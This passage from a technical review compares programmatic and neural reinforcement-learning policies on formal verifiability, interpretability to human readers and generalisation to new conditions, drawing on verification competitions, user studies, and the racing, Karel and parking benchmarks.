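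Bastani and colleagues needed a different tree to prove stability. Neither the first tree nor its neural teacher was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. They took a standard control method as the new teacher and extracted a tree with one test and a linear formula in each leaf. The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else and always decreasing while the controller runs. This is a stricter condition than for a barrier function, which only must not increase. The solver found a Lyapunov function in 3.9 seconds for a polynomial approximation of the equations.

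The proved region includes every state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of the goal. The proof uses only the leaf that contains the goal, so the region can't extend past the point where the tree switches formulas.

### How far network verifiers have come

In 2018, Verma and colleagues wrote that the best neural network verifiers could not check their racing network in a reasonable time. They noted that Reluplex had been tested on networks up to 300 nodes wide, while their network had three layers of 600 nodes each.

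A solver also treats many neural networks as programs full of "ifs". A ReLU unit, the most common kind in these tests, outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit therefore has two cases, and a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations of them, or about 2 × 10^90. For a decision tree, verifying a property of a single step takes at most one check per leaf.

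In practice, newer verifiers avoid most of the combinations. They first calculate a rough range for each unit's sum. If the sum is certain to be positive, the unit needs no case split. The verifier splits the remaining units into cases only where the ranges are too loose to give an answer. α,β-CROWN, which works this way and runs largely on graphics cards, won the contest described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Engineers can now call it from MATLAB, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates this on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions.

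The racing network has a little over 700,000 weights. The contest included networks with up to 138 million, so size alone no longer rules out trying to verify it. However, the questions about the largest networks are narrow, such as whether small changes to the pixels of one image can change its label. The networks are much smaller in benchmarks that involve control over time. One benchmark on the stability of a small drone uses a network with 275 parameters, and another on safety certificates for control systems uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000.

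Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a separate event for networks that control a moving system. One of the four tools, CORA, calculates every state the system could reach from a box of starting states. These are some of its results:

| System | Hidden layers | Length of run | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following one that brakes | 5 of 20 units | 5 s | proved | 3 s |
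| Car steering to a goal | 1 of 500 units | 10 s | proved | 8 s |
| Drone with 12 state variables | 3 of 64 units | 5 s | proved | 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 of 256 units | 40 s | undecided | 95 s |

CORA proved 14 of 23 properties, found violations of seven and left two undecided. In the docking task, the simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated set of reachable states grew too large to be useful.

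One of the 14 proofs is for a network that balances a pole on a cart. The network has to bring both to rest near the centre within eight seconds and hold them there for two more. The proof uses the nonlinear equations of motion. If the network acts every 0.02 seconds, the proof covers 500 decisions, compared with ten steps in the proof for VIPER's tree. However, it took 227 seconds, and CORA had to shrink the box of starting states to 40 percent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3 percent of its volume.

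Training can also make a network easier to verify. Sasaki and colleagues include two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points.

Both programs and neural networks can now be verified. Small programs still seem to have an advantage when a proof has to cover unlimited time, because a simple controller often has a simple invariant. All the control tasks in the 2026 event covered a limited time, but the stability benchmark in VNN-COMP shows that verifiers are also being applied to unlimited-time questions about networks. Programs are also easier to repair. Neither event tested programmatic policies, so the size of their advantage on a given task is unclear.

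### Checking 174 controllers from a language model

Language models usually write controllers in Python, which is harder to verify than a small domain-specific language. The software-verification contest reported in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (2026) doesn't cover Python. For their steel-rolling controllers, Siboni and colleagues wrote a translator that turns Python into conditions for Z3.

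It handles arithmetic, comparisons, "if" statements and common functions such as `min` and `round`. It can't handle arrays or calls to helper functions. When a property depends on code that it can't translate, the system runs the controller on 207 test inputs instead. These are the results for all 174 controllers:

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Tested only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rolls the slab below its target thickness | 174 | 0 | 0 |
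| Never exceeds the machine's limit | 174 | 0 | 0 |
| Never asks for a negative cut | 174 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits at least as long when the grain is smaller | 98 | 0 | 76 |
| Never rolls faster when the force is higher | 45 | 2 | 127 |
| Never cuts less when the slab is thicker | 0 | 0 | 174 |

The results in the first three rows depend on a mask, a list of permitted cuts that the simulator gives the controller at every step. Z3 proved that every cut on the list has these properties. The simulator also enforces the list, so it would block an unsafe request anyway. These proofs therefore reveal little about the code the language model wrote, much as the bounds on the racing programs added little because that simulator already clips commands.

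The next two rows are about the code itself. For the rule about force, the verifier makes two copies of the controller, gives them the same inputs except for a higher force in the first, and uses Z3 to search for a case where the first copy rolls faster. Z3 found such a case for two controllers.

An earlier version of the translator gave a much better result in the last row, "proving" the property for 63 controllers, including the best one. When that version couldn't translate an assignment, it kept the variable's old value, so it treated the best controller as if it always chose a cut of zero. With a target of 5 mm, that controller actually cuts 2.0 mm from a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm from a 7.05 mm slab, which violates the property. The 207 tests also missed this violation. The check on waiting times compared a fixed formula with itself, so it "proved" its property for all 174 controllers.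 Fixing this bug reduced the number to 98.

Siboni and colleagues found these mistakes because they ran the audit on the whole collection. The corrected translator marks a value as unknown whenever it can't follow the code. The whole audit takes a median of 0.05 seconds per controller, so a designer could run it on every program a language model proposes.

Its proofs still apply only to runs that finish without an error and to inputs within stated ranges, such as a machine limit between 20 and 50 mm. In tests with a limit of 60 mm, some controllers crashed.

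### What has to be true outside the proof

Network verifiers can have bugs as well. VNN-COMP, a competition for these tools, deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. One of its benchmarks consists entirely of false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find, so a tool that reports a proof of any of them probably has a bug.

Even a correct proof about a moving system applies only to the model it uses. In the drone benchmark with 275 parameters, the equations of motion are a small neural network trained to approximate the drone, so a proof of stability applies to that approximation. To extend it to the real drone, someone would have to bound the difference between the two or measure it in flight.

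The readings also have to be accurate enough. If the robustness distances for VIPER's Pong tree are in pixels, an object detector that is off by 5 pixels could change the tree's move.

Finally, the property checked has to be the one people care about. None of the rules for the steel controllers required progress, so the audit missed the jobs on which the best controller got stuck. Siboni and colleagues suggest requiring the controller to cut at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows a 1 mm cut. This rule would have caught the problem, since the 0.7 mm cut from the 7.05 mm slab breaks it.

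## Are programmatic policies easier to understand?

Researchers have seldom tested on people whether programmatic policies are easier to understand. Proofs don't settle the question, because a computer can check a proof about a program that nobody understands. In 2018, Verma and colleagues called interpretability "a qualitative metric" and printed some of their racing programs instead of running a test. They treated any program that fit their language and sketch as interpretable, which is a loose standard. Each condition in the racing sketch can give each of the 29 sensors a weight and add a constant, and their search could nest five conditions, so a program could have 150 constants in its conditions alone and still count as interpretable.

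Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) point out in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* that a neural network is also a program, written in a language for adding layers and nodes. So writing a policy as code can't be enough to make it easy to follow.

### What a reader should be able to do

Someone who understands a policy should be able to do at least three things, and a researcher can measure how often people succeed and how long they take:

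- predict the policy's next action in a given situation
- find a fault in the policy
- edit the policy so that its behaviour changes as intended

People may be good at one of these and bad at another. The cruise-control program from earlier cuts the throttle to zero when the car in front is less than 30 metres away, so anyone can predict what it will do at 25 metres.

Its fault is harder to see. It is in the integral term, 0.01 × (sum of gaps so far). Suppose the target is 100 km/h and the car spends 30 seconds behind a lorry doing 60. The gap is 40 at each of the 30 readings, so the sum grows by 1,200 and the term by 12. If full throttle is 1, a term this large will make the car accelerate far past 100 km/h once the lorry turns off. Engineers call this integral windup. Once someone has found the fault, it is easy to fix by summing only the last few gaps, as Verma and colleagues did.

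### Rebuilding a program from its description

Bashir and colleagues replace the human reader with a language model, GPT-4. It receives a program and a description of its language, and explains the program in plain words. A second copy of the model checks the explanation for programming jargon and, if it finds any, requests a new one. A third copy gets the explanation but not the program, and writes five programs from it. The score for a set of programs is

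score = average of B(original, rebuilt)

where B measures how similarly two programs behave, from 0 to 1, and only the best of the five attempts counts.

The prompt forbids line-by-line explanations because the model could otherwise dictate a neural network's weights one at a time, which would produce a perfect copy without anyone understanding the network.

The first test used ten ordinary C programs for tasks such as sorting, and ten programs that did the same tasks but had won a contest for unreadable code. Every ordinary program scored 1 and every contest winner scored 0. Bashir and colleagues then took 20 programs that a search had produced for the strategy game MicroRTS, and ten that people had written. They made harder versions by adding 10 or 23 lines that do nothing to the search-produced programs, and 38 or 71 such lines to the human-written ones.

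| Programs | Measure of similarity | Original | Some padding | More padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a search | same action | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Written by a search | same match result | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Written by people | same action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Written by people | same match result | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The score fell with each addition of useless lines and was 0.73 with 23 of them. Two different programs picked from the search's results also chose the same action 73 percent of the time, so by this measure that explanation was no better than a random guess from those results.

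The ranking is what one would hope for, but it rests on the assumption that padding makes a program harder for people to understand, and no people took part in the study. Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may know more about strategy games than the beginner who is supposed to learn from the program. The model may also fail on a language that is unfamiliar to it but well known to the people who use it. A stronger model than GPT-4 might understand the program despite the padding, which would raise the scores without making the programs any easier for a person.

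An explanation can also be incomplete even when the program rebuilt from it behaves exactly like the original. In one example, the original program used a nested loop to give training workers priority over everything else. The rebuilt program had no such loop, but it behaved identically because, early in the game, the player lacks the resources or ability to do anything that would compete with training workers. Someone who learned the strategy from the explanation might get it wrong in a game where the player starts with more resources.

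### Run time and file size

The 2025 study in which Kohler and colleagues distilled neural teachers into about 40,000 small policies also used no human readers. They used the time a computer takes to choose an action as a stand-in for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the policy's size in bytes as a stand-in for the effort of reading the whole policy.

Both numbers depend heavily on the software, so Kohler and colleagues first translated every policy into plain Python without loops or array operations. Before that step, policies of the same type got almost the same score regardless of how many parameters they had.

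The two measures can rank policies differently. A balanced decision tree with 127 tests needs seven comparisons to choose an action, while a tiny neural network with eight inputs, two layers of four units and four outputs needs 64 multiplications. But reading the whole policy means reading 127 tests in the tree and only 64 weights in the network (leaving out the constants added at each unit). In the study, too, trees did better on time, while networks could do better on size.

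Kohler and colleagues are somewhat reassured by older user studies, which found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations. Those studies reasonably support the time measure, but neither that measure nor the size measure reflects whether a reader can tell what the variables mean. In the translated programs, the inputs appear as `s[0]` and `s[1]`. Renaming one of them `cart_position` would help a reader, but it would make the file larger and its size score worse.

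### Two studies with people

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, did ask people. Nineteen machine-learning practitioners rated four Pong policies from 0 to 10 on how clearly each showed which inputs matter, how well they could follow it, how far they trusted it and how easily they could correct it. The paper's own method, which turns decision trees into Python, came first on every count with this program (rewritten here with a name for the difference in height):

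```
height_gap = player_y - ball_y
if height_gap <= -0.59 then
    if ball_x <= -0.61 then up
    else if height_gap <= -0.81 then down
    else stay
else if ball_x <= 0.05 then
    if enemy_y <= 0.25 then down else up
else if height_gap > -0.43 and ball_x - ball_y > -0.20 then up
else stay
```

The runner-up was a set of nine weighted logical rules. The other two policies were a group of polynomials over two dozen position readings and a list of rules so long that the questionnaire split it in two. The program's win isn't surprising, and the ratings don't show how much of it came from being code and how much from being short.

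The questionnaire answers are also only opinions. The questionnaire told participants that they did "not have to carefully read" the policies, and nobody had to predict a policy's action, find a fault in a policy or edit one.

This program has a fault in one branch, where it moves the paddle according to the opponent's height instead of the ball's. The fault doesn't show in the score because the opponent follows the ball so closely that the two heights are 99.9 percent correlated. After the researchers replaced `enemy_y` with `ball_y`, the program played as well as before and no longer did worse against an opponent that stands still after returning the ball. Earlier work had corrected the same fault in a neural network by retraining it with the opponent hidden, which takes much more effort than changing one word. But the researchers already knew from that work what to look for, so the edit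 doesn't show that a reader would have noticed the fault unprompted.

Their other main edit makes a less convincing case for programs. In the submarine game Seaquest, the policy earned points by shooting enemies and rarely brought rescued divers to the surface. Adding one line at the top, which sends the submarine up under a simple condition, raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6 to 98.5 percent. Adding that line doesn't require understanding the 32-node tree below it, and the same line could go in front of a neural network. The Pong edit, like a change to one of ProRL's scheduling rules, does require finding the right place in the existing program.

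Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) come closer to a real test in *ReShap*. They showed fifty participants four situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree, and asked which action the tree would select. They recorded the participants' answers, their response times and their trust in the tree on a five-point scale, and conclude that the method preserves comprehension and trust.

However, the tree tests 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network produces by compressing the screen. In one example from the paper, feature 13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81, so the reader goes right. Feature 7 is 0, below 1.97, so the reader goes left. Feature 11 is 11.71, below 20.08, so the answer is action 7. A reader can get this right by comparing decimals, without knowing whether a ghost is nearby. Qian and colleagues list giving the features a meaning as future work. The study also tested only one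 type of model, so it can't show whether a tree is easier to follow than the alternatives.

How well a reader can predict the controller also depends on whether the program is the controller or only a description of one. If the tree chooses the actions, a reader who follows it correctly will always predict them. If the network chooses them, the reader will be wrong wherever the tree and the network disagree. In a lunar landing task, one of Qian and colleagues' trees agreed with its network in 78 percent of states, so even someone who read the tree perfectly would mispredict the network in the other 22 percent.

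### Short code with meaningful variables

"Readable code" can vary widely in complexity. Zhu and colleagues found a linear rule for an upright pendulum, push = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × speed. The condition their shield uses to decide when to fall back on this rule is a polynomial of degree four with coefficients of up to five digits. VIPER's policy for Pong is a tree with 769 nodes.

| Policy | To work out one decision | To read all of it |
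|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | 2 multiplications | 2 constants |
| Shield condition | up to 15 terms, after predicting the next state | up to 15 coefficients |
| Pong tree | about 9 comparisons, if balanced | 384 tests |

A reader can understand the linear rule at a glance because the signs of its two constants show which way it pushes. The polynomial can't be read this way, because its terms partly cancel and which of them dominate depends on the angle and speed. An engineer can still plot it to see the shape of the safe region, since it has only two variables, but can't do this for a system with 15.

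The Pong tree has the opposite problem. Each test is trivial and a patient reader could trace any single move, but no one could hold the strategy formed by all 384 tests in mind. Kohler and colleagues (2024) similarly call VIPER's trees explainable but not interpretable.

Shortness and familiar names aren't enough if the program combines the variables in odd ways. The same paper copies an expert's rule for fertilising maize. The expert applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser on days 39, 45 and 80 after sowing. The extracted program reproduces the expert's actions exactly, but it does so with tests like these:

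```
nitrogen - days_planting < -17.50
nitrogen - biomass < -930.64
```

Subtracting a number of days from an amount of nitrogen has no agricultural meaning. The program does it because the method's trees can subtract any input from any other, which is useful in Pong, where the difference between two heights is a distance. An agronomist confirmed that the program relies on sensible inputs, but the expert's three dates are much easier to remember than the program. A farmer who wanted to fertilise a week later would also find no obvious number to change in it.

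Qian and colleagues' linear formula for Ms. Pac-Man has a similar defect in its output. In one state it gives 6.76, which rounds to action 7. The action numbers are only labels, so a coefficient that raises the result from 6 towards 7 doesn't represent an increase in anything. The formula also plays badly, earning 64 percent of one network's return and 42 percent of another's.

### What a shorter program costs

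A search that cares only about return has no reason to keep a program short. It will accept any extra branch that helps a little, and the reader pays for it. VIPER's tree needed 127 nodes to score 20 in Pong and 769 to score 21, so the last point cost 642 nodes. A designer could make the search weigh the two by maximising

return − λ × (number of nodes)

where λ is the price of a node. The smaller tree wins whenever λ is above 1/642, or about 0.0016 points per node. The tie-break that Verma and colleagues used for nearly equal lap times, in favour of fewer conditions, is a rule of this kind. The price has to come from someone's judgement of what readability is worth, and the studies above don't give much guidance on that.

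Some ways of shortening a program don't change its behavior. Kohler and colleagues' 2024 method merges branches that lead to the same action, and a designer can also delete conditions that are always true.

How much performance a simpler policy loses depends on the task. In the 2024 experiments, trees with only 16 nodes beat their neural teachers on textbook control tasks and three Atari games. Trees with 64 nodes matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games, but fell short in Tennis and failed on two walking and hopping robots. The 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues found that policies for a lunar lander could be simplified up to a point without losing return, and that the more complex policies failed to solve Pong.

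The number of inputs was the best predictor of how complex a good policy had to be. Pong has 20 inputs in that study and Seaquest has 180, and none of the small policies solved Seaquest. Many of Seaquest's inputs are positions of similar objects, such as sharks and submarines, and a tree needs a separate test for each. Kohler and colleagues suggest adding loops to the language so a single rule could cover every enemy on the screen.

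## Do programmatic policies cope better with new conditions?

A loop keeps a program short and can also handle more repetitions than occurred in training. "Climb one step until you reach the marker" works on a staircase of ten steps or a hundred. This is a good reason to expect programs to do well in *out-of-distribution tests*, where conditions differ from those in training. Several early papers reported that programs did much better than neural networks in such tests. In 2025, Rajabpour and colleagues revisited three of the benchmarks and found that neural networks could often do as well when trained differently.

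### The early results

Verma and colleagues took NDPS programs and neural networks that had learned to drive on two racing tracks and ran them on four others without further training. The programs finished all four tracks, while the networks crashed on every one after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. In the PROPEL experiments a year later, networks again crashed much more often than programs on new tracks, though Verma and colleagues conceded that PROPEL's results on those tracks left "much room for improvement".

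Trivedi and colleagues used LEAPS to find Karel programs on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 squares, then ran them on grids of 100 × 100. The programs for climbing stairs and for getting through a maze kept their perfect scores. The program for FourCorner, where the robot has to visit each corner, stayed at 0.45. The score fell from 0.81 to 0.21 in TopOff, where the robot has to add a marker to every marked square in the bottom row, and from 0.45 to zero in Harvester, where it has to collect a marker from every square.

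The programs explain both failures. The bottom row of the small TopOff grid holds three markers on average, and the program that LEAPS found tops up three times. Its Harvester program is a fixed list of actions with no loop. Writing a policy as code therefore doesn't help it handle a larger grid unless the search finds the right loop.

Trivedi and colleagues also kept the grid small and changed the layout of the markers. In TopOff, each of nine squares may hold a marker, which gives 2⁹ = 512 layouts. LEAPS's program scored 0.81 across all layouts when the search used all of them, and 0.67 when it used only 5 percent (about 26). The score of a network given the whole grid as input fell from 0.32 to 0.13. On Harvester, however, LEAPS's score fell from 0.45 to 0.01, while that of VIPER's decision tree, which can't contain loops, fell only from 0.51 to 0.44. Harvester has 2³⁶ layouts, about 69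 billion, and 5 percent of that is still more than any search could use. LEAPS's drop there may therefore be due more to luck, or to how the layouts were chosen, than to a shortage of examples.

The third result came from state machines that Inala and colleagues synthesised for leaving a parking space. The gap between the two parked cars was 12 to 13.5 metres in training but 11 to 12 metres in the test, so the car had to move back and forth more times to get out. The state machine succeeded every time, while the neural networks mostly failed.

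Inala and colleagues tried seven other tasks, and networks coped with the new conditions on four of them. In one of the four, the test pendulum was up to five times as heavy as the lightest one in training. The state machine pushes the pendulum in the direction it is already swinging. This works for any number of swings and needs no memory of earlier ones, so a network can learn it too. The networks did worse when the test had a longer obstacle course, or when it required balancing a pole twice as long, and for five minutes instead of five seconds.

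Inala and colleagues tried training the network on tighter parking spaces. As they widened the range of gaps, its test results improved at first and then got worse, because it no longer learned the training task well. State machines trained on a narrow range could beat networks trained on the full range.

### Racing with a more cautious reward

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the racing programs finished the new tracks because they drove more slowly. With a weight β on forward speed, the racing reward described earlier is

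V × (β × cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|)

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line, with −1 and 1 at the edges. In the original reward, β is 1. If the car points along the track, the bracket is then 1 − |d|, which is positive everywhere between the edges, so driving faster always raises that step's reward.

Rajabpour and colleagues set β to 0.5, so the bracket becomes 0.5 − |d|. This is negative once the car is more than halfway to the edge, where slowing down raises the reward. For a car at d = 0.6 and 100 km/h, the original reward is 40 and the cautious one is −10.

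The table shows lap times. The last column shows how many networks with the cautious reward finished. For the new tracks, it counts only networks that had learned their training track.

| Track | NDPS program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 76% |
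| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 69% |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | all 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | all 4 |

So a neural network can drive on tracks it has never seen, but most of these networks never learned to drive. Of all the networks that began training on the easy track, including those that failed to learn, only a third could finish CG Track 2. Of those that began on Aalborg, 27 percent could finish the other two hard tracks. Caution may have made Aalborg harder to learn, since 73 percent of these networks failed there, compared with 40 percent in the PROPEL experiments, although those used different training settings.

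This matters less than it may seem when comparing networks with NDPS, because a designer can see which networks fail on the training track and discard them. NDPS also depends on a network that has learned to drive.

The samples are also too small to show which kind of driver is more reliable. If each network's true chance of finishing Alpine 2 were only 47 percent, all four networks would still finish about one time in 20. The NDPS results come from three programs per training track. If each program had a 76 percent chance of finishing CG Track 2, as the cautious networks did, all three would finish 44 percent of the time.

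The PROPEL results fit the idea that slower driving explains the programs' success. PROPEL's trees lapped faster than its PID programs and did worse on new tracks, though still better than the networks. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL programs would also fail on new tracks if the search could find programs that drive faster.

The cautious networks' own lap times give less clear evidence. On the easy track, these networks drove more slowly than the program, yet about a quarter of them failed on CG Track 2. On Aalborg, they drove faster than the program, and all of them finished the new tracks. Average speed therefore can't be the whole explanation. But where a car slows down matters a great deal, and lap times don't show that.

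The experiment also changed more than the reward. Rajabpour and colleagues took the results for the original reward from the 2018 paper and trained only the cautious networks. They used their own settings, including a small penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. Training networks with each reward in the same setup would show how much of the improvement comes from caution.

### A network with eighty possible inputs

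Rajabpour and colleagues changed what the network observes in Karel. They gave a small network only the four yes-or-no readings that a Karel program can use (three for whether a square is clear and one for whether a marker is present), plus the robot's last action.

The network's input includes the last action because the four readings can be ambiguous. A robot going up a staircase and one going down it can get the same readings, even though they need to do different things next. The last action lets the network distinguish the two cases.

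Each cell in this table gives the score on the small grid, then the score on the 100 × 100 grid. An LSTM is a network with a built-in memory of earlier steps.

| Task | LEAPS program | Network that sees the whole grid | LSTM with the four readings | Small network with the four readings and last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.13, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.04 | 1.00, 1.00 |
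| TopOff | 0.81, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.01 | 0.63, 0.15 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.00 | 0.36, 0.37 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.02 | 0.59, 0.04 |

The small network had a perfect score on four of the five large grids, and LEAPS did on two. The size of the grid made so little difference because the network's possible inputs are the same on any grid. Four yes-or-no readings have 16 combinations, and the last action can be any of five, so there are only 80 possible inputs after the first move. A table with 80 rows could hold the whole policy, so it hardly matters whether a network or a program computes it.

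The zeros for the network that sees the whole grid show that it failed to learn a harder task, not that it failed to transfer. Its input has a fixed size and it can't run on a larger grid, so Trivedi and colleagues trained a new one from scratch at 100 × 100. A network built to accept grids of any size did test transfer. Its score fell from 1.00 to −0.20 on StairClimber, where it walked away from the stairs, and from 0.97 to 0.01 in the maze.

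The comparison also slightly favours the new network. Rajabpour and colleagues tried a range of training settings (the values they list allow 216 combinations) and used the best one, but they took LEAPS's scores from the 2021 paper. They also left out hill climbing, which had already done better than LEAPS on the smaller grids.

Harvester remains unsolved at 100 × 100. The language seems able to express a solution, because Trivedi and colleagues print a hand-written Harvester program that uses only "while" loops and contains no fixed counts, so it shouldn't depend on grid size. They think LEAPS didn't find this program because it is longer and more complex than most of the programs used to train LEAPS.

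### Parking, where neither was reliable

For the parking task, Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 neural networks. They tested each one from 100 starting positions with the gaps used in training and 100 with the tighter gaps.

| | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Success rate, tighter gaps | 16% | 18% |
| Solved all 100 training positions | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
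| Solved all 100 tighter positions | 2 of 30 | none |

The state machines and the networks have nearly the same success rates in the tighter spaces. The state machines lost only 10 points between training and test, against 68 for the networks, but this is a weak reason to prefer them because they already failed three-quarters of the time in training.

These results look very different from those in the 2020 paper, partly because Inala and colleagues trained each method five times and reported the run that did best in training. If one state machine in 15 is perfect, the best of five will be perfect about 29 percent of the time. Inala's group may also have been lucky, or the two groups may have run the method differently.

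Choosing the best run is reasonable, since a designer would do the same, but it only helps if success in training predicts success in the test. Training success was a better predictor for the state machines. Both machines that solved every training position also solved every tighter one, while none of the six networks that solved every training position did. If all eight had been equally likely to transfer, there would have been a 1 in 28 chance that the two successes were both state machines. This suggests that the state machines transfer more reliably, but the evidence comes from only two of them.

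So the average success rates give no reason to prefer state machines for parking. The results do suggest that, among policies that have fully learned the task, state machines may be more likely than networks to handle a tighter space, but it takes many attempts to get such a state machine.

### What produced the gap

Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that much of the difference in the early papers arose because programs tend to use few inputs and to be worse at getting the last bit of reward from the training conditions.

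Unneeded inputs are a problem because they can match the right action by coincidence. In a small maze, a network that sees the whole grid might learn to turn left whenever there is a wall in the top corner, because that happened to work in training. In a new maze, that wall doesn't indicate which way to turn. A robot that senses only the neighbouring squares can't learn such a rule and is more likely to learn something like "follow the wall on the right", which works in larger mazes too.

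Each cause is supported by only one of the three tasks, however. The cautious racing networks still read all 29 sensors, so racing doesn't test sparse inputs. The Karel experiment changed the view, the type of network and the memory all at once. The local view isn't enough by itself, because the LSTM had the same four readings and scored 1.00 in the small maze but 0.04 in the large one. One possible reason is that runs on a large grid last much longer, so the LSTM's memory may end up in states that never occurred in training.

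The original Karel results contain another hint that the local view matters. On FourCorner, the LSTM kept its score on the large grid just as LEAPS did, although both scores were low.

It also matters whether a person or the program search chose the inputs. In Karel, the designer of the language limited every program to four readings, so giving a network the same readings only makes the comparison fair. In racing, NDPS had 29 sensors to choose from and found steering programs that read just one. To give a network equally sparse inputs, a person would have to know in advance which sensors to leave out. The search for a short program selects them automatically, which is an advantage, although other methods of choosing inputs might do the same for a network.

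A later version of this work, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (2026), reports that networks trained with such changes can match or exceed the programs on all three tasks. It also starts to set out when a type of policy should cope with new conditions. One requirement is that at least one policy of that type can cope with them. Inala and colleagues made the same point in 2020, and added that the training method must be able to find that policy from limited data.

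The parking task shows why both requirements matter. A policy can repeat the manoeuvre without any loop or modes if it knows its last action:

```
if last action was forwards then
    if front gap > 0.31 then forwards else backwards
else
    if rear gap > 0.33 then backwards else forwards
```

(The rules for finally driving away are left out.) The car runs this code again at every step, and this repetition acts as a loop. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that a decision tree could therefore express the solution, and that a recurrent network could represent it too. However, they couldn't find a neural policy that reliably handled the tighter spaces.

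### A maze that needs a list

Other tasks might show what programs are good at, even if racing, Karel and parking don't. Rajabpour and colleagues propose problems that require a *stack* or a *queue*, two kinds of list that can grow as long as needed. A program removes the newest item first from a stack and the oldest item first from a queue.

Their example is a maze with corridors two squares wide. In the usual Karel maze, the robot always has a wall beside it and can follow that wall to the goal. In the wider maze it may have no wall to follow, so to find the shortest route it has to keep track of where it has been.

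A robot could do this with a stack, adding each move as it goes. When it reaches a dead end, it takes the moves off one by one and does the opposite of each until it gets back to the last junction. The same code works for a route of ten moves or a thousand, although the stack gets longer.

A recurrent network, by contrast, has to store everything in a fixed number of values. Recording which squares it has visited takes one yes-or-no value per square, or 400 for a 20 × 20 grid and 10,000 for a 100 × 100 grid. The network tested had 64 memory units. Such networks can carry out any computation in theory, but only if their values are precise enough, and in practice they are more limited. Small errors also add up in a network, whereas a stack returns every move exactly. If a network recalls each move correctly 99 percent of the time, it gets all of a 100-move route right only 37 percent of the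 time.

To find a program for the maze, Rajabpour and colleagues used FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. After 21 rounds, it had written a version of *breadth-first search*, a standard method for finding shortest paths:

```
put the starting square in a queue
until the goal comes out of the queue:
    take the first square out of the queue
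    add its open neighbours to the end, unless already visited
```

The program takes squares from the queue in order of their distance from the start, so the first route it finds to the goal is a shortest one. It scored perfectly on both the 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 mazes, while the recurrent network scored 0.09 and 0.11.

The two policies weren't solving the same problem, so this result isn't a clear win for programs, and the other tasks didn't provide one either. In the proposed task, a robot senses only the squares around it. But the prompt for FunSearch included instructions for reading the position of every wall and of the goal, and the resulting program uses both to plan the entire route on a map before the robot moves. The network apparently had to explore with only local readings.

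Breadth-first search would also be a poor method for a robot without a map, because it assumes that the robot can jump from one square to another. Suppose two corridors lead away from the start in opposite directions, each ten squares long. The search looks at the first square on the left, then the first on the right, then the second on the left, and so on. On a map, that means looking up 20 squares. A robot walking to them in that order would take 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 20 = 210 steps. If it walked to the end of one corridor, came back and then tried the other, it would take 30. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge the assumption about jumping. They also mention a stack-based search, which would suit a walking robot better, but FunSearch didn't produce it.

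There are other reasons to treat the result as a demonstration. FunSearch was run once and the network 30 times. Breadth-first search is in most programming textbooks, so the language model had almost certainly seen it many times, while the network had to learn from scratch. The network hardly ever reached the goal even in the small maze, so its score in the large one can't show how well it would transfer something it had learned.

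A fairer test would give both policies the same information, either the full map or only the local readings. It could also include a neural network with a stack attached, a design that already existed when Verma and colleagues reviewed earlier work in 2018. The argument for programs would still be reasonable, because a program can use an exact stack, while a plain network has to learn to imitate one. But this argument applies only to languages that can store stacks or queues. Karel has no variables, so a Karel program couldn't store a queue, and FunSearch could use one only because it was writing Python.
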